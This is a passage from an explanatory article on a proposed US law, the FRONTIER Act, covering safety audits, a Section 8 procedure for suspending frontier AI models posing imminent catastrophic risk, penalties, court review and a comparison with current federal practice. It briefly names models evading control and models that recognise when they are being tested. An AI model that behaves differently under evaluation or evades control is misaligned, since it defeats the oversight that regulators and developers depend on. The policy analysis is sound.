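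The audits would be more demanding. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and uncensored records, and would report whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The company would pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Companies that broke the reporting and audit rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

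### How Section 8 would stop a model

Section 8 contains the power to refuse. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The procedure would be:

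1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination, and gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. It has to describe the danger, the restrictions and the criteria for lifting them. It lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule on the request within 30 days of receiving it. The government must share the information it relied on and bears the burden of proof.
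4. To continue the restriction, the secretary issues a final order with written facts and reasons. This lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding each time.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A company could also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The order would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly changing and renaming the model.

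Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, less than 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue in August. The criminal penalty would probably deter executives more, because anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Lutnick would have found it much harder to justify the June order under these rules. He would have had to explain how Amazon's finding could contribute to a catastrophe, and Anthropic could have replied that Haiku 4.5 produced the same code. But the Act would not have got Anthropic into court any sooner. A judge generally could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. A second provisional order would need materially different facts.

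Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an action that ignored this rule. The clause responds directly to the events of June, but officials could get around it in at least two ways. They could give a different ground, such as use by a foreign military, which is close to what the laws cited in Lutnick's letter covered. They could also act against models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, which the clause doesn't protect. Kaplan says that most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fell below that threshold. The secretary could not use Section 8 against those models either, however dangerous they were. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, although it would need to be lowered if training keeps getting more efficient.

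The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. Like the chip bills, it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### Rules against discretion

| | Federal practice since June 2026 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None; the hacking tests are classified and the August framework was unpublished in mid-October | A definition of imminent catastrophic risk in the law |
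| Deadlines | Up to 30 days for voluntary early access; none for the export controls | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final order, renewable |
| Reasons | None in the letter of 12 June | A preliminary basis at once; written findings for a final order |
| Appeal | Negotiation, or a constitutional lawsuit | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a court |
| Room for favouritism | Very wide | Narrower, but one political appointee still decides |

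The current practice's one real advantage is that it can change as fast as the models do. Officials did not need a new law to respond to Mythos, and they could ask OpenAI for a staged release instead of imposing a ban. A statute written in 2023 would probably have focused on the wrong dangers. But the government could have acted just as quickly without secrecy, by attaching a page of reasons to the order it sent Anthropic that Friday.

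A shall-issue licence would leave the least room for favouritism, and it would suit requirements that officials can check against a list, such as registration, network isolation during tests or the identity of a security firm. It would work badly for judging whether a new model is safe. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and a company could meet every published criterion and still have built a dangerous one, so somebody needs the discretion to refuse in those cases.

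The FRONTIER Act would give that discretion to the commerce secretary, who would issue the order, could choose the officer who hears the company's objections, and would make the final determination. An under secretary responsible for AI security would give advice, but the secretary could ignore it. Mark and Scher list an impartial decision-maker among the basic requirements of due process, so a court might object to this arrangement. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days, but the bill requires public disclosure only of final orders, so the public might not learn why a provisional order had taken a model off the market.

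Under ARI's plan, by contrast, officials would need a court's permission to keep a model stopped for more than 72 hours. Judges may know little about AI, and 72 hours is not long to prepare technical evidence. But judges would only have to decide whether the government had evidence for its claim, not run the tests themselves, and they are harder to dismiss than a cabinet member who displeases the president. The difference in time also matters commercially, because a 45-day suspension could set a company back as much as Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay, even if the order turned out to be a mistake.
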